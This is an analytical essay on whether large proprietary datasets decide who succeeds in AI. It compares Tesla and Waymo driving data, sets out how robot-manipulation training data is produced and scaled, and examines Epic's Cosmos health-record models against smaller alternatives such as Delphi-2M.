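Comparing Tesla and Waymo is a rough test of whether the volume of data determines who succeeds. Tesla collects data from its customers' cars, which run driver-assistance software called Full Self-Driving (Supervised). The customer has to watch the road and is legally responsible for the car. Waymo operates its own, much smaller fleet of cars without human drivers.

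Tesla customers drove 670 million supervised miles in 2023, 2.25 billion in 2024 and 4.25 billion in 2025, according to Teslarati, a Tesla news site. Tesla put the running total at more than 27.5 billion kilometres (about 17 billion miles) by November 2026, as reported in 新浪汽车's *特斯拉：截至2026年11月，特斯拉辅助驾驶已陪伴全球车主行驶超275亿公里* (2026). These totals need some caution because Tesla's *Article 39* page, which supports its requests for regulatory exemptions, gives nearly 2 billion miles for 2025, less than half of Teslarati's figure.

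Tesla's driverless miles are far fewer but growing fast. Its taxis had covered 380,000 miles without supervision by July 2026, according to Compton's *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (2026), and a million by early September, according to Dow's *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (2026). In December Tesla announced 10 million. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* says it was unclear whether this included supervised trips, but *特斯拉无人驾驶网约车服务累计里程已超1000万英里* (2026), in the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻, reports that Tesla called them driverless miles. If so, the taxis must have averaged at least 800,000 miles a week from mid-October, about 50% more than in their best week until then, which is plausible given how fast the service was growing.

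| | Tesla | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised miles in customers' cars | About 17 billion (November 2026) | None |
| Driverless miles in total | 10 million, if all were unsupervised (December 2026) | 271.3 million (June 2026) |
| Driverless miles a week | 558,000 (best week to late October 2026) | 3.90 million (average, April to June 2026) |
| Sensors | Cameras | Cameras, lidar and radar |

*Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla drove 438,000 driverless miles in Austin in one October week, against 406,000 for Waymo. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, then declared the race over. But Waymo's figure was its weekly average for the spring, and Austin was one of its smaller markets. If Waymo kept up its spring pace, it had driven about 360 million driverless miles by early December.

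Tesla is well ahead of Waymo in volume of driving data, though volume isn't all that matters. An event that happens once in 10 million miles would turn up about 1,700 times in Tesla's supervised miles and 27 times in Waymo's driverless ones. Tesla's customers drove 28.8 million miles a day in May, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Needed 10 Billion Miles to Unlock True Self-Driving* (2026). At that rate, they cover the distance in Waymo's entire scaling study in less than five hours. Musk had said Tesla needed 10 billion miles of data for unsupervised driving, and before that 6 billion, according to Electrek. Tesla passed 10 billion in May. In October it was still promising unsupervised driving in customers' cars for the following year, according to Lambert's *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (2026).

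Not every mile driven becomes training data, however. Uploading every camera image from millions of cars would cost a great deal, so a carmaker has to choose which moments to keep. Human supervision also limits what the data can show. If the customer grabs the wheel as the car nears the cyclist, Tesla learns that the customer was worried, but not whether the software would have braked in time. Without a human driver, the log records the full result of the software's decision. Waymo argues that there is no substitute for experience without a human driver, because human supervisors unconsciously prevent some situations from developing.

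Waymo's driving experience is also geographically narrower. Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area account for 89% of its driverless miles, whereas Tesla's customers drive in many countries and had covered nearly 3.8 billion miles on city streets by May.

Tesla's recent growth is the best evidence that its data are worth something, though its late start may have helped it as much as its data did. Tesla reached 10 million miles about 18 months after its first taxi rides, while Waymo took ten years to reach the same number. But Waymo started in 2009 as a Google project, before most of the AI methods that both companies now use existed.

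### Rival explanations for Waymo's lead

Waymo attributes its success partly to its sensors. Lidar measures distance directly, and radar works through heavy rain and fog. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, told Axios that the company's models were much better at perception with cameras, lidar and radar together than with any of them removed (Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026)). If he is right, a camera-only system lacks a variable, as described earlier, and its irreducible error is higher however many miles it records. Tesla is betting that a good enough model can work out distance and speed from images, as human drivers do.

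Another difference is that Waymo's cars carry detailed maps, which some of its rivals consider unnecessary. The maps let the car's computer focus on what has changed, such as a temporary stop sign. Making them also requires putting cars on the streets, but a company can map a city with far less driving than it would take to encounter every rare event there.

Validation and caution may matter more than either. A separate system checks every path Waymo's model proposes and can reject dangerous ones. Waymo also runs tens of billions of miles in simulation, and an automated critic picks out poor driving for its engineers to study. Thirumalai says Waymo tried pure end-to-end models and found they could not meet its safety standard at its operating scale. Tesla has chosen that design, and Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, reads Waymo's account as criticism of Tesla's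 choice. Waymo calls the attempt to turn driver assistance into full autonomy a "false summit".

Waymo's account serves its own interests, as Axios points out. Its standards, if regulators adopted them, would favour the company with the longest record. But Waymo's safety record is strong. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million driverless miles, 82% lower than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers on similar streets. US law requires Waymo to report these crashes, so outside researchers can check them.

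Tesla's evidence is weaker. Its software has one major collision per 5.3 million supervised miles, against one per 660,000 for the average American driver, but Electrek reports that Tesla counts crashes differently from the official data it uses for comparison. The customer supervising the software could also prevent some collisions. Tesla's taxis had 14 crashes in roughly 800,000 miles up to January 2026, or one every 57,000 miles, according to Fortune (2026). Many of these crashes may have been minor, so the figure is not comparable with Waymo's injury rate.

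In July Tesla said that its 380,000 unsupervised miles had produced "zero notable incidents", but that distance is too short to prove much. Waymo puts the rate for human drivers in Austin at 3.25 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, a person driving 380,000 miles would have about 1.2 such crashes on average and a 29% chance of none. Over 10 million miles, human drivers would have about 33, so Tesla's taxis have now gone far enough for a useful comparison of injury crashes. Serious injuries are rarer, at fewer than two in 10 million miles, so comparing them would require a much longer record.

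Nobody can say how much of Waymo's lead comes from its data, because there are only two companies to compare and they differ in so many ways. Billions of supervised miles were not enough to put Tesla ahead, but it is unclear whether driverless miles give Waymo a lasting advantage. Waymo describes a feedback loop in which its cars' mistakes become training data and the improved cars go on to drive more miles. A newcomer cannot start such a loop until its cars are safe enough to drive without a human.

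### What an outsider can use

Several holders of driving data have released some of it, though little compared with what they hold. Naumann and colleagues list the sizes of four popular public collections. Nvidia released a larger one in October 2025, made up of 20-second camera and lidar recordings from 25 countries.

| Collection | Hours of driving | Access |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 15 | Public |
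| Waymo Open Motion Dataset | 574 | Public, for non-commercial use |
| Lyft | 1,001 | Public |
| nuPlan | 1,282 | Public |
| Nvidia Physical AI Autonomous Vehicles | About 1,700 | Public |
| Nvidia's data in Naumann and colleagues | 8,192 | Private |
| Waymo's data in Baniodeh and colleagues | 447,000 | Private |

Nvidia sells chips and software to companies that build driverless cars, so it gains when more of them succeed. Waymo competes with those companies, and its licence forbids them to use its data in a commercial product.

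A model trained on 1,700 hours of driving would have an average error only about 6% higher than one trained on 8,192 hours, according to Naumann and colleagues' curve. But that average mostly reflects staying in lane, which made up 92% of the driving, and the public collections are weakest on rare events. An outsider can partly make up for this by choosing what to record. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which adding rare scenarios improved a model more than adding scenarios at random.

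Jeon and colleagues' experiments show how far a university group can get with public data and a free simulator. They used Waymo's motion dataset, leaving out scenes with traffic lights or overpasses, which the simulator could not handle. Models that imitated the recorded drivers stopped improving at around 20,000 nine-second scenes, or 50 hours. Other models learned by trial and error in the simulator, a method called reinforcement learning. With only 10,000 scenes as starting points, they collided much less than the imitation models and covered 99% of the distance to their goals.

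Simulated practice thus replaced a lot of recorded driving, at least on easy streets. But both kinds of model responded poorly in near-collisions, because they registered the dangerous vehicle too late. When the researchers corrected a model's internal prediction of where that vehicle was going, the planned path became safer.

A simulator also needs realistic traffic. The laws of motion are public, but developers have to learn from driving logs how a cyclist or an impatient van driver reacts to a braking car. Waymo can build its simulated drivers from far more logs than a university can.

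World models may reduce this advantage. A world model generates video that continues a scene in response to the car's actions, and a developer can add snow or make a cyclist swerve. The British start-up Wayve trained one on 4,700 hours of driving, about a hundredth of the data in Waymo's scaling study, and Nvidia gives away its Cosmos world models. Because such models can learn partly from general video, they may represent events that no test car has recorded. But a video that looks realistic can still be wrong about braking distances or how people behave, and a developer without real recordings would find it hard to tell. Waymo also has a world model, which it adapted from one by its sister company Google DeepMind.

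An outsider can also work with a carmaker. Nissan, for example, plans to sell cars with Wayve's software from its 2027 financial year. Such a deal can give a start-up access to a large fleet that it could not afford on its own, because customers pay for the cars. The data it gets from the fleet depends on the contract, the sensors the carmaker installs and whether drivers agree to share recordings. At first, the data will come from supervised driving, which Tesla already has in abundance.

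### What the EU Data Act lets drivers pass on

In the European Union, drivers have some control over the data. The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives users of a connected product a right to the data it generates and lets them have the manufacturer send that data to a third party. If a driver asks a carmaker to send the car's data to a start-up, the carmaker must supply the data it can readily obtain, at the same quality as it has itself. It may charge the start-up reasonable compensation, but it can charge a small company or a non-profit research organisation no more than the cost of supplying the data.

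The right covers raw and lightly processed data, such as speed and braking, but not what the carmaker's software infers from them, such as a prediction that a cyclist will swerve. Camera images are harder to get. The car may delete them after use, leaving the carmaker with nothing to send, and any it keeps show passers-by, who have rights under data protection law. The carmaker can also insist on protection for its trade secrets and, in exceptional cases, refuse to share them.

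The Act forbids the driver and the start-up from using the data to develop a connected product that competes with the one that generated the data. The start-up could use the Lyon driver's data to offer repairs or insurance, but not to build a rival car. The ban does not cover related services, which are software that a product needs to perform one of its functions. A company that sells driving software to other carmakers might argue that it is developing a related service, but it is unclear whether a court would agree. The Act also bars companies designated as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act from receiving data in this way, which appears to exclude Waymo because it is part of Alphabet.

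The EU has therefore made opposite choices for search and for cars. Google must give its search logs to rivals so that they can compete with it, but a carmaker's data may go to almost anyone except a company building a competing car. The ban matters because a rival could otherwise feasibly collect enough data. A thousand drivers who each cover 8,000 miles would drive 8 million miles in a year, more than Waymo used in its scaling study.

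## Robots: training data that nobody had

A carmaker can collect driving data from cars its customers already own, but a company that wants to build a robot for emptying dishwashers has no such fleet, because hardly any robots work in kitchens. Factories have used robot arms since the 1960s, but most arms repeat one fixed motion, and their owners save little of the data. In robot manipulation (handling objects with a gripper or mechanical hand), no company began with a large archive of data that others lacked.

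### What a robot learns from

Suppose a robot arm has to move a wet glass from a dishwasher to a shelf. A recording of one attempt contains images from several cameras, the angle of each joint, how wide the gripper is open and the commands sent to the motors. Some robots also measure force, such as how hard the gripper presses on the glass. A label records whether the glass reached the shelf unbroken.

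As Potter explains in *How to Train Your Robot* (2026), the model receives the images and the robot's state at one moment and predicts what the arm did next. The training program compares this prediction with the recorded movement and adjusts the model. A web page may explain that wet glass is slippery, but it doesn't contain the joint angles or pressure needed to lift a particular glass. A YouTube video shows the glass moving, but it doesn't include the motor commands or pressure, and distances are uncertain in a flat image.

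*Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (Goldberg, 2025) compares the data available for training robots with the data used to train large vision-language models. Ken Goldberg is a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-founder of Ambi Robotics, which makes package-sorting robots. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset reported by then held about one year of recordings. Goldberg wrote that, at that rate of collection, a general-purpose robot trained on as much data as ChatGPT would arrive in 100,000 years.

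The comparison is rough, since an hour of reading and an hour of folding towels may not teach a model the same amount. Data collection also sped up quickly. Three months later, *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from the American start-up Generalist, reported 270,000 hours of recordings, or 31 years. Generalist was adding over 10,000 hours, more than a year of recordings, every week. In August 2026 another start-up, Dyna Robotics (2026), announced a model trained on more than a million hours, or 114 years. By that count the gap had shrunk from 100,000-fold to about 900-fold, though Dyna's recordings show people and lack the robot commands that Goldberg's definition requires.

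### How developers make the data

In teleoperation, a person uses controls to steer a real robot through the task. The recording matches the robot exactly, but each worker needs a robot. Potter adds that operators often can't feel what the robot is touching, and that only a fraction of the recordings are useful. Generalist also says teleoperated movements are slow because of the missing sense of touch, delays and poor visibility.

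A hand-held gripper lets workers collect training data without a robot. The worker does the job with a pair of jaws that has a camera attached and tracks its own position. The recorded path can then serve as movement data for a robot with similar jaws. Li Yuan's *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展* (2026) reports that Generalist uses this approach and has sent thousands of the devices to homes, warehouses and factories.

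Other companies pay people to wear a head-mounted camera while they cook, tidy or assemble things. This leaves their hands free, but software has to work out their movements from the images. topicqueue's *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* mentions an open design for a head-mounted recorder with parts costing less than $200.

Simulation needs only computing time once someone has built the scene, and the program tracks every position and force in it. Goldberg says it works well for robots that walk or fly but is unreliable for handling objects, where an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. GAUGE, a study summarised by topicqueue, compared three simulators with measurements of real objects. The largest errors occurred in sudden impacts, fast-moving cloth and soft objects changing shape, so simulation is poorly suited to teaching robots to fold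 laundry.

Companies rarely publish what an hour of data costs them. Li Yuan quotes an estimate by Ding Yan, joint technology chief of the Chinese company Lumos Robotics, that a rival copying Generalist's first 270,000 hours would need four to six months to make the devices, then at least 1,000 people working for six months to a year. With 1,000 people, each would produce only 270 hours, or one to two usable hours per working day. If each worker cost $30,000 a year, an assumed figure, the labour would cost $15 million to $30 million, or roughly $55 to $110 per usable hour. *Generalist AI raises $400M at $2B valuation* (Dotson, 2026) reports that Generalist raised $400 million in June 2026, so such an archive is affordable for a well-funded rival but not for a university group.

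### What more hours have bought

Generalist trained versions of its GEN-0 model on different amounts of data, then trained each further on 16 sets of tasks. More of the general data reduced the error on all 16. Generalist fitted this formula to the results:

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

D is the amount of data, and D_c and α are constants that depend on the task. The formula omits the irreducible error from the learning curve, which can distort the exponent. Model size mattered too. Models with a billion parameters soon stopped benefiting from more data, while those with six or seven billion kept improving.

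Generalist also concluded that the quality and diversity of data matter more than its volume. It compared eight datasets from its recording partners, but the resulting prediction errors differed by less than 5%, which is weak support for such a broad claim.

Generalist released GEN-1 in April 2026. It first trained the model on more than 500,000 hours of data, none of it from robots, and then on about an hour of robot data for each task.

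| Task | Success with no general training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum cleaner | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The difference between the first and second columns shows the value of the archive, because the untrained version was otherwise the same model. The change from the second column to GEN-1 is harder to interpret, because Generalist roughly doubled the data but also used more computing power, improved its training methods and let the model learn from its own attempts.

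A newer version needs even less data for each task. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports 59% success on ten tasks after the model saw a single demonstration, and 83% after five minutes of data per task. Generalist has not said how many hours of training data went into GEN-1.5. Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at Nvidia, told readers to be cautiously optimistic, because success depends on how closely a new task resembles something in the training data.

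Dyna tested the effect of data volume more clearly by training one design on four amounts of human video. It then gave each version the same further training on robots and tested it on 14 tasks. topicqueue gives the average scores.

| Hours of human video | Average score | Turning a key in a lockbox |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 28% | 0% |
| 100,000 | 45% | 0% |
| 1,000,000 | 53% | 90% |

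If one treats the missing percentage points as errors, each tenfold increase in data removed about 16% of them, an exponent of about 0.08. This is close to the average that Jones and Tonetti calculated for image recognition. An outsider with a tenth of Dyna's data would score only eight points lower on this measure, but could not turn the key at all. As with rare events in driving, the average hides tasks that are impossible with a smaller dataset.

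Dyna chose and scored these tests itself and has released neither the model nor the data. Other groups have found the same general pattern over shorter ranges. Nvidia's *EgoScale* (2026) used 20,854 hours of human video and found that every doubling of the data lowers the model's error by the same amount, a log-linear relation. The Chinese retailer JD saw no levelling off at 53,000 hours, according to topicqueue.

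### Turning a hand into a gripper

Human video must be converted before it can replace robot recordings. In *Ego2Robot*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a complete conversion procedure, which they applied to about 1,940 hours of first-person footage.

Suppose the footage shows somebody picking up a mug. Software first locates 21 points on the hand in every frame. It then replaces the hand with a gripper that has two jaws. One jaw takes the position of the thumb tip. The other takes a weighted average of two fingertips:

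p = 0.7 × index + 0.3 × middle

If the index fingertip is 7 centimetres from the thumb and the middle fingertip is 5 centimetres away in the same direction, the gripper's jaws are 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 5 = 6.4 centimetres apart, and its centre lies halfway between them. The program smooths the path and slows the movement by a factor of 1.7 to 4, because people move faster than teleoperated robots.

The picture must also change, so one program erases the person's arm and fills in the background. Another searches for a place where the robot could stand and reach the mug, then draws the robot arm into the scene, hiding any part that would be behind an object. Automatic filters discard movements that the robot couldn't make, and a vision-language model checks that the finished video still shows the original task.

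Wang and colleagues repeated this for 15 types of robot arm and obtained 18,561 hours, over a third less than the 29,100 hours that 15 full copies would have contained. The increase is also less impressive than it sounds, because the new hours show the same human movements with different robots drawn over them.

To test the data, the researchers trained models on various mixtures and then gave each one 50 demonstrations of each of 50 simulated tasks. The table shows success when the lighting, background and other conditions varied at random.

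| Data in the general training | Success |
|---|---|
| Human video, unconverted | 28.1% |
| Human video converted for one type of robot | 31.7% |
| Human video converted for 15 types | 33.5% |
| Converted for 15 types, plus the unconverted video | 37.3% |
| Robot data only | 50.9% |
| Robot data and converted video in equal parts | 53.5% |

The models in the last two rows all processed the same number of frames, so longer training does not explain the mixture's improvement. Converted video alone was much worse than robot data. Adding it to robot data helped most with variety. With equal parts of each, success on unfamiliar objects rose from 29.3% to 39.6%, but performance on one type of arm, the Franka, fell from an already poor 7.0% to 5.3%.

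Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, left out the redrawing. Working largely at the start-up Physical Intelligence, they treated a person as one more type of robot and recorded 14 hours of people doing four tasks. They took a model already trained on data from many robots and trained it further on a mixture of robot data and this human video. In each test the robot faced something that only the human video covered.

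| What was new to the robot | Score without human video | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| A spice rack in an unfamiliar home | 32% | 71% |
| A dresser in an unfamiliar home | 25% | 50% |
| New objects on a table to clear | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs by colour | 57% | 78% |

The gain from human video depended on how varied the model's earlier robot training was. Models with no robot training, or with a quarter of the available variety of scenes and tasks, did not benefit, but models with three-quarters or more did. This suggests that human video is more useful to companies that already have diverse robot data than to newcomers without it.

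Generalist and Dyna, however, report good results with no robot data in the general training. The most likely explanation is scale, since Kareer and colleagues used hours of human recordings and those companies used hundreds of thousands of hours. An outsider may therefore not need a large archive of robot data, but only if they collect an enormous archive of human recordings or use a model from someone who has.

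### What the video leaves out

A hand holding a glass looks much the same whether it squeezes gently or hard. Kareer and colleagues did not estimate how far a hand was open while it held something, so their model learned to control its gripper from robot data alone. Wang and colleagues' method reduces five fingers to two jaws, which loses movements such as rolling a screw between the fingertips.

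The converted actions are also a guess at what a robot would do. Human video contains no robot commands, so *HuRo* (2026), a similar method, derives each command from the positions that the robot would have to pass through. A robot that follows the right path can still fail if the object is heavier than it looks or starts to slip. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026), a survey, warns that erasing the hand from the video can also alter the object or the place where the hand touched it, which is the part of the image that matters most.

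The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) describes tests of a method called EgoEngine that show how much correction can help. Training directly on human video gave 3% success. Adding a component for robot actions raised this to 43%, and the full procedure reached 51%. Because about half the attempts still failed, practice on real robots remains necessary, though an hour may be enough for an easy task.

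### Who will own the archives

Several companies now have large private collections, while the public ones are much smaller.

| Collection | Hours | Source | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROID, usable part | 230 | Teleoperation | Public |
| Open-AoE | 2,000 | First-person video | Public |
| Ego4D | 3,976 | First-person video | Public |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | Over 100,000 | Hand-held grippers | Public model |
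| Ambi Robotics | About 200,000 | Robots at work | Private |
| Generalist, for GEN-1 | Over 500,000 | Devices that people wear or hold | Private |
| Dyna | Over 1,000,000 | First-person video | Private |

The figures for the first three come from *Ego Guidance* (2026), which shows how much work public data can require. It had to drop a third of DROID because attempts had failed, nothing moved or labels were missing. Ego4D had no usable action labels. *Ego Guidance* reached about 8,000 hours by combining many robot datasets. Open X-Embodiment, in which laboratories pooled recordings from 22 types of robot, made such combinations common, but it can't match the volume that companies collect.

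Obtaining raw footage is less of an obstacle than converting it into training data at scale, which takes a great deal of engineering. HumanNet, a research collection, contains roughly a million hours of first-person video, but Label Studio, whose business is data labelling, calls such video raw material. Lorica (2026) reports in *Something changed in how AI gets fed* that Dyna had to raise its processing capacity from 14,000 to 440,000 hours of recordings a week. An outsider can read how Wang and colleagues convert video but would still have to build and run a system of that size.

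Contracts with workplaces could make some of the data exclusive. Generalist buys recordings from several partners, and the humanoid robot maker Figure records in people's homes. If a company had the sole right to film in a factory that makes an unusual product, rivals might find no equivalent. For ordinary work such as folding shirts or packing boxes, rivals can pay somebody else to do the same work on camera. Ding thinks a new team would need more than a year to catch up with Generalist. Yet Dyna announced twice as many hours of data four months after GEN-1, so Generalist's lead in volume did not last. An hour of head-camera video, however, probably contains less information than an hour recorded with a tracked gripper.

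Some companies also run large centres where people teleoperate robots all day. Local governments in China have supported such centres, which could lower the cost of entry for Chinese companies while excluding foreign developers, depending on who may use the recordings. Chinese developers have, however, shared some of their data and models. The robot maker AgiBot has published a large collection of teleoperated recordings, which Wang and colleagues used. Xiaomi has released the model it trained on more than 100,000 hours of gripper data, along with the code for adapting it. A university group that downloads this model gets much of the benefit of that data and needs to record only its own tasks.

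Working robots are the most likely source of data that outsiders cannot reproduce. Their records include the forces, slips and failures that video of people lacks, and a company can collect these records only if customers trust its robots with real work. Ambi's machines collected the equivalent of 22 years of data in four years while sorting more than 100 million packages. Goldberg argues that such records improve the robots and help them learn related jobs, as when Ambi went from sorting packages to stacking them. That would be a data feedback loop. Goldberg has a stake in Ambi, and the example covers a narrow range of work.

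Dyna's robots already work in hotels, restaurants and laundromats, so Dyna could build a similar archive. But one of its results suggests that records from each workplace may not be essential. At a customer's site where the new model had received no training, 87% of its work met the customer's quality standard, compared with 46% for the previous model. A competitor with an equally good general model could presumably start work at the same site without Dyna's records.

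## Health records: Epic's database and its alternatives

Robot companies have to pay people to produce training data, but hospitals already have data because they record every visit in order to treat and bill patients. These records are sensitive and scattered among thousands of organisations, so a developer's main problem is getting access to them. Epic Systems, an American company that sells record-keeping software to hospitals, has combined the records of more than 300 million people.

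### What a coded history contains

Suppose a 58-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes sees her doctor. The doctor enters a diagnosis code, prescribes metformin and tests her HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the past few months. Four months later the level is still high, so the doctor adds a second drug. The following year she has a heart attack and spends five days in hospital.

A textbook explains that high blood sugar damages arteries, and a trial report gives the second drug's average effect on the people who enrolled. Neither records the order and timing of events in an ordinary patient's life, or the outcomes of patients who would not have been admitted to any trial. A model can learn from the literature that this woman's risk is above average, but to learn how often patients with her history have a heart attack within two years, it needs many such histories. These must include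 patients who stayed well, and nobody writes case reports about them.

### A database for contributors

Epic has 42% of the American hospital market, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Particle Health's antitrust lawsuit against Epic moves forward*. Its customers can contribute de-identified records to a shared database called Cosmos, which merges a patient's records from different health systems into one history. A council elected by the contributors governs Cosmos. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) reports 310 contributing health systems and 16.3 billion encounters, such as office visits and hospital stays. By 2026, Cosmos had 23 billion encounters, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation*.

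Only health systems that contribute data may use Cosmos or the applications based on it. When the hospital group Advocate Health joined in February, its researchers gained access to diagnoses, prescriptions and test results from far more patients than their own hospitals treat (Advocate Health, 2026). A well-funded start-up with no patients therefore lacks access that a university can get if its hospital uses Epic. The rule gives hospitals a reason to contribute data, and may also give them a reason to stay with Epic if changing supplier would mean losing access.

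### From a history to simulated futures

Waxler and colleagues, most of whom work at Epic, trained a family of models called Comet on Cosmos. They first turned each patient's history into a sequence of tokens, each representing a medical event or part of one. Part of the diabetic woman's history would look like this.

| Event | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| An office visit starts | The type of visit, the department and any complaint |
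| Diagnosis of type 2 diabetes with high blood sugar, code E11.65 | Two tokens, E11 and 65 |
| Order for metformin, code A10BA02 | Three tokens, A10, BA and 02 |
| HbA1c result | The name of the test, and which tenth of all results the value falls in |
| Four months pass | One token that means three to six months |

Comet learned to predict the next token in patients' medical histories. The full dataset covered 118 million adults and contained 115 billion events, or 151 billion tokens. The researchers set aside a tenth of the adults for testing. The vocabulary has 7,105 tokens and leaves out doctors' notes, scans and blood pressure.

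To estimate the woman's risk of a heart attack within two years, a program gives the model her history so far. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the history and repeats. Each time token moves the clock forward by the geometric mean of its limits, so "three to six months" counts as √(3 × 6), or 4.2 months. The program simulates many futures in this way and calculates

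P = futures with the event / (futures with the event + futures that reach two years without it)

If 6 of 60 futures contain a heart attack, 51 reach two years without one and 3 run out of tokens before then, the estimate is 6/57, or 10.5%. If those three had reached two years without a heart attack, the estimate would have been 10%. Discarding unfinished futures can therefore raise the estimate, especially for patients with many events in their records.

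With 60 simulated futures, the smallest risk the method can report above zero is about 1.7%. That is coarse for predicting a first diagnosis of a disease such as dementia, which fewer than 1.5% of test patients received within two years. More simulations give finer estimates but take more computing time.

### What the scaling result measures

Waxler and colleagues trained models of different sizes to find the best use of a computing budget C. The best number of parameters grew as C^0.520 and the best number of training tokens as C^0.512, so with ten times the budget, the best model was about 3.3 times as large and trained on about 3.3 times as many tokens. As the training error fell, performance on nearly all the medical tasks rose along an S-shaped curve, and on most tasks it had not levelled off.

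The best ratio was about 1,000 training tokens per parameter, far above the roughly 20 that a well-known study recommended for language models. The largest Comet model, with a billion parameters, processed 1.7 trillion tokens by going through the training data about 12 times. This suggested that even Cosmos was small for a model of that size.

For Epic's next model, Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues (*Curiosity-0826-4B*, 2026) tuned the training settings, shuffled the data more thoroughly and changed how tokens represent events. The best ratio fell to about 75 tokens per parameter. Much of the apparent need for data had evidently come from how Epic trained its models and encoded its data, and an outsider could improve those methods too.

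The number of tokens a model processes also differs from the number of patients in its training data. Neither study trained the same model on, say, a tenth of the patients to see how much worse it performed, so the scaling result doesn't show how much having fewer records would handicap an outsider.

### One model against many

The researchers compared Comet with models trained separately for each of 78 tasks. They mostly measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who had the event than to a random patient who did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

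| Prediction | Largest Comet model against the best single-task model |
|---|---|
| Outcomes in type 2 diabetes | Better on most tasks |
| Diagnoses in patients treated for high cholesterol | Worse on all |
| Outcomes in high blood pressure | As good or better on 6 of 10 |
| Acute episodes of a chronic disease | Better on 4 of 5 |
| First diagnosis of a disease within two years | Better on 1 of 6 |
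| Readmission within 30 days | Better, 0.770 against 0.717 |
| Number of visits and admissions in a year | Smaller error for all three types |

Comet did better at predicting first diagnoses of all six diseases on another measure, which gives more weight to whether flagged patients really become ill. It also did well at telling similar diseases apart. Among patients who turned out to have one of nine diseases of the liver, pancreas or bile ducts, it flagged the correct disease more often than any of the other eight. But its predictions may partly reflect what doctors already suspected, as shown by the tests they had ordered.

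The single-task models each learned from at most 5 million histories, less than 5% of Comet's training set. The strongest generally used decision trees based on how often each code appeared, ignoring the order of events. For a single well-defined question, a developer may need only a few million records, and the order of events sometimes adds little. Comet's clearest advantage was that one model could handle all 78 tasks without further training. Waxler and colleagues did not compare it with a general language model reading the same records, so the study doesn't show how much of Comet's performance a developer could get from medical text.

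### What Epic has released since

Epic now calls this family of models Curiosity. In February 2026 it opened the first models to researchers at organisations that take part in Cosmos. Epic's *A Discussion About Curiosity—and the Future of Healthcare AI* describes the accompanying tools as a way to explore a patient's projected future.

The newer model, with 4.3 billion parameters, draws on records from 191 million patients, including 49 million children. It also covers blood pressure, births and deaths. Nagarathnam and colleagues found that AUROC for readmission rose from 0.772 to 0.799, and that the average error in predicting the length of a hospital stay fell from 2.85 to 2.77 days. Scores for first diagnoses barely changed, and the score for asthma fell slightly. The largest gains were in predicting laboratory results, where errors fell by 18% to 46%. The new model sorts these results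 into 30 ranges instead of 10. This probably helped, but the study does not separate its effect from those of the larger model and extra data.

Nagarathnam and colleagues write that several gaps remain before routine clinical use is feasible, including a lack of tests on new patients as they receive care. Epic says it will evaluate Curiosity for each use before putting it into daily work. More than 85% of Epic's customers already use its AI, according to HIT Consultant (2026), but that figure covers other products, such as an assistant that answers patients' questions about bills. Still, the figure shows that Epic has an advantage besides its data. It can put a finished model into software that doctors already have open, whereas a start-up has to persuade each hospital to install its product.

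### What others did with fewer records

A much smaller and more accessible dataset than Comet's was enough to train a general disease model. In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (*Nature*, 2025), Artem Shmatko and co-authors trained Delphi-2M on health data from about 400,000 volunteers in UK Biobank. Comet's training set had over 250 times as many people. Researchers in many countries, including those at companies, can apply for approval to use UK Biobank's data.

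Delphi-2M predicts the rates of more than 1,000 diseases from a person's age, sex, earlier diagnoses and a few other facts, such as smoking. Its average score on UK participants who were not in its training data was about 0.76, and Shmatko and co-authors found it comparable to existing models for single diseases. Like Comet, it can simulate how a person's health might develop.

Epic's newer model scored 0.769 for a first diagnosis of asthma in adults, but this score isn't directly comparable with Delphi-2M's 0.76. Shmatko and co-authors compared people of the same sex and similar age, whereas Epic's test compared adults of all ages. For a disease that becomes more common with age, a model given only patients' ages would do well on a test like Epic's but hardly better than chance on Delphi-2M's. The two projects also defined diseases differently and predicted over different periods. Ranking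 the models would require testing both on the same patients.

Their coverage is easier to compare. Delphi-2M's training data doesn't include drug orders, laboratory results or hospital visits as events, so the model can't predict next month's HbA1c or how long a patient will stay in hospital. Adding more volunteers would not remove that limit, because their records would lack the same events. This matters much less to a developer interested mainly in long-term disease risk.

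Shmatko and co-authors also tested Delphi-2M on 1.9 million people in Denmark without retraining it. It scored about 0.67, against about 0.69 on a similar test of later diagnoses in UK Biobank, so a model trained on British volunteers kept most of its accuracy in Denmark's general population. They also trained a model entirely on synthetic histories from Delphi-2M, and it was only slightly less accurate. If a holder of real records released synthetic histories like these, an outsider could train on them.

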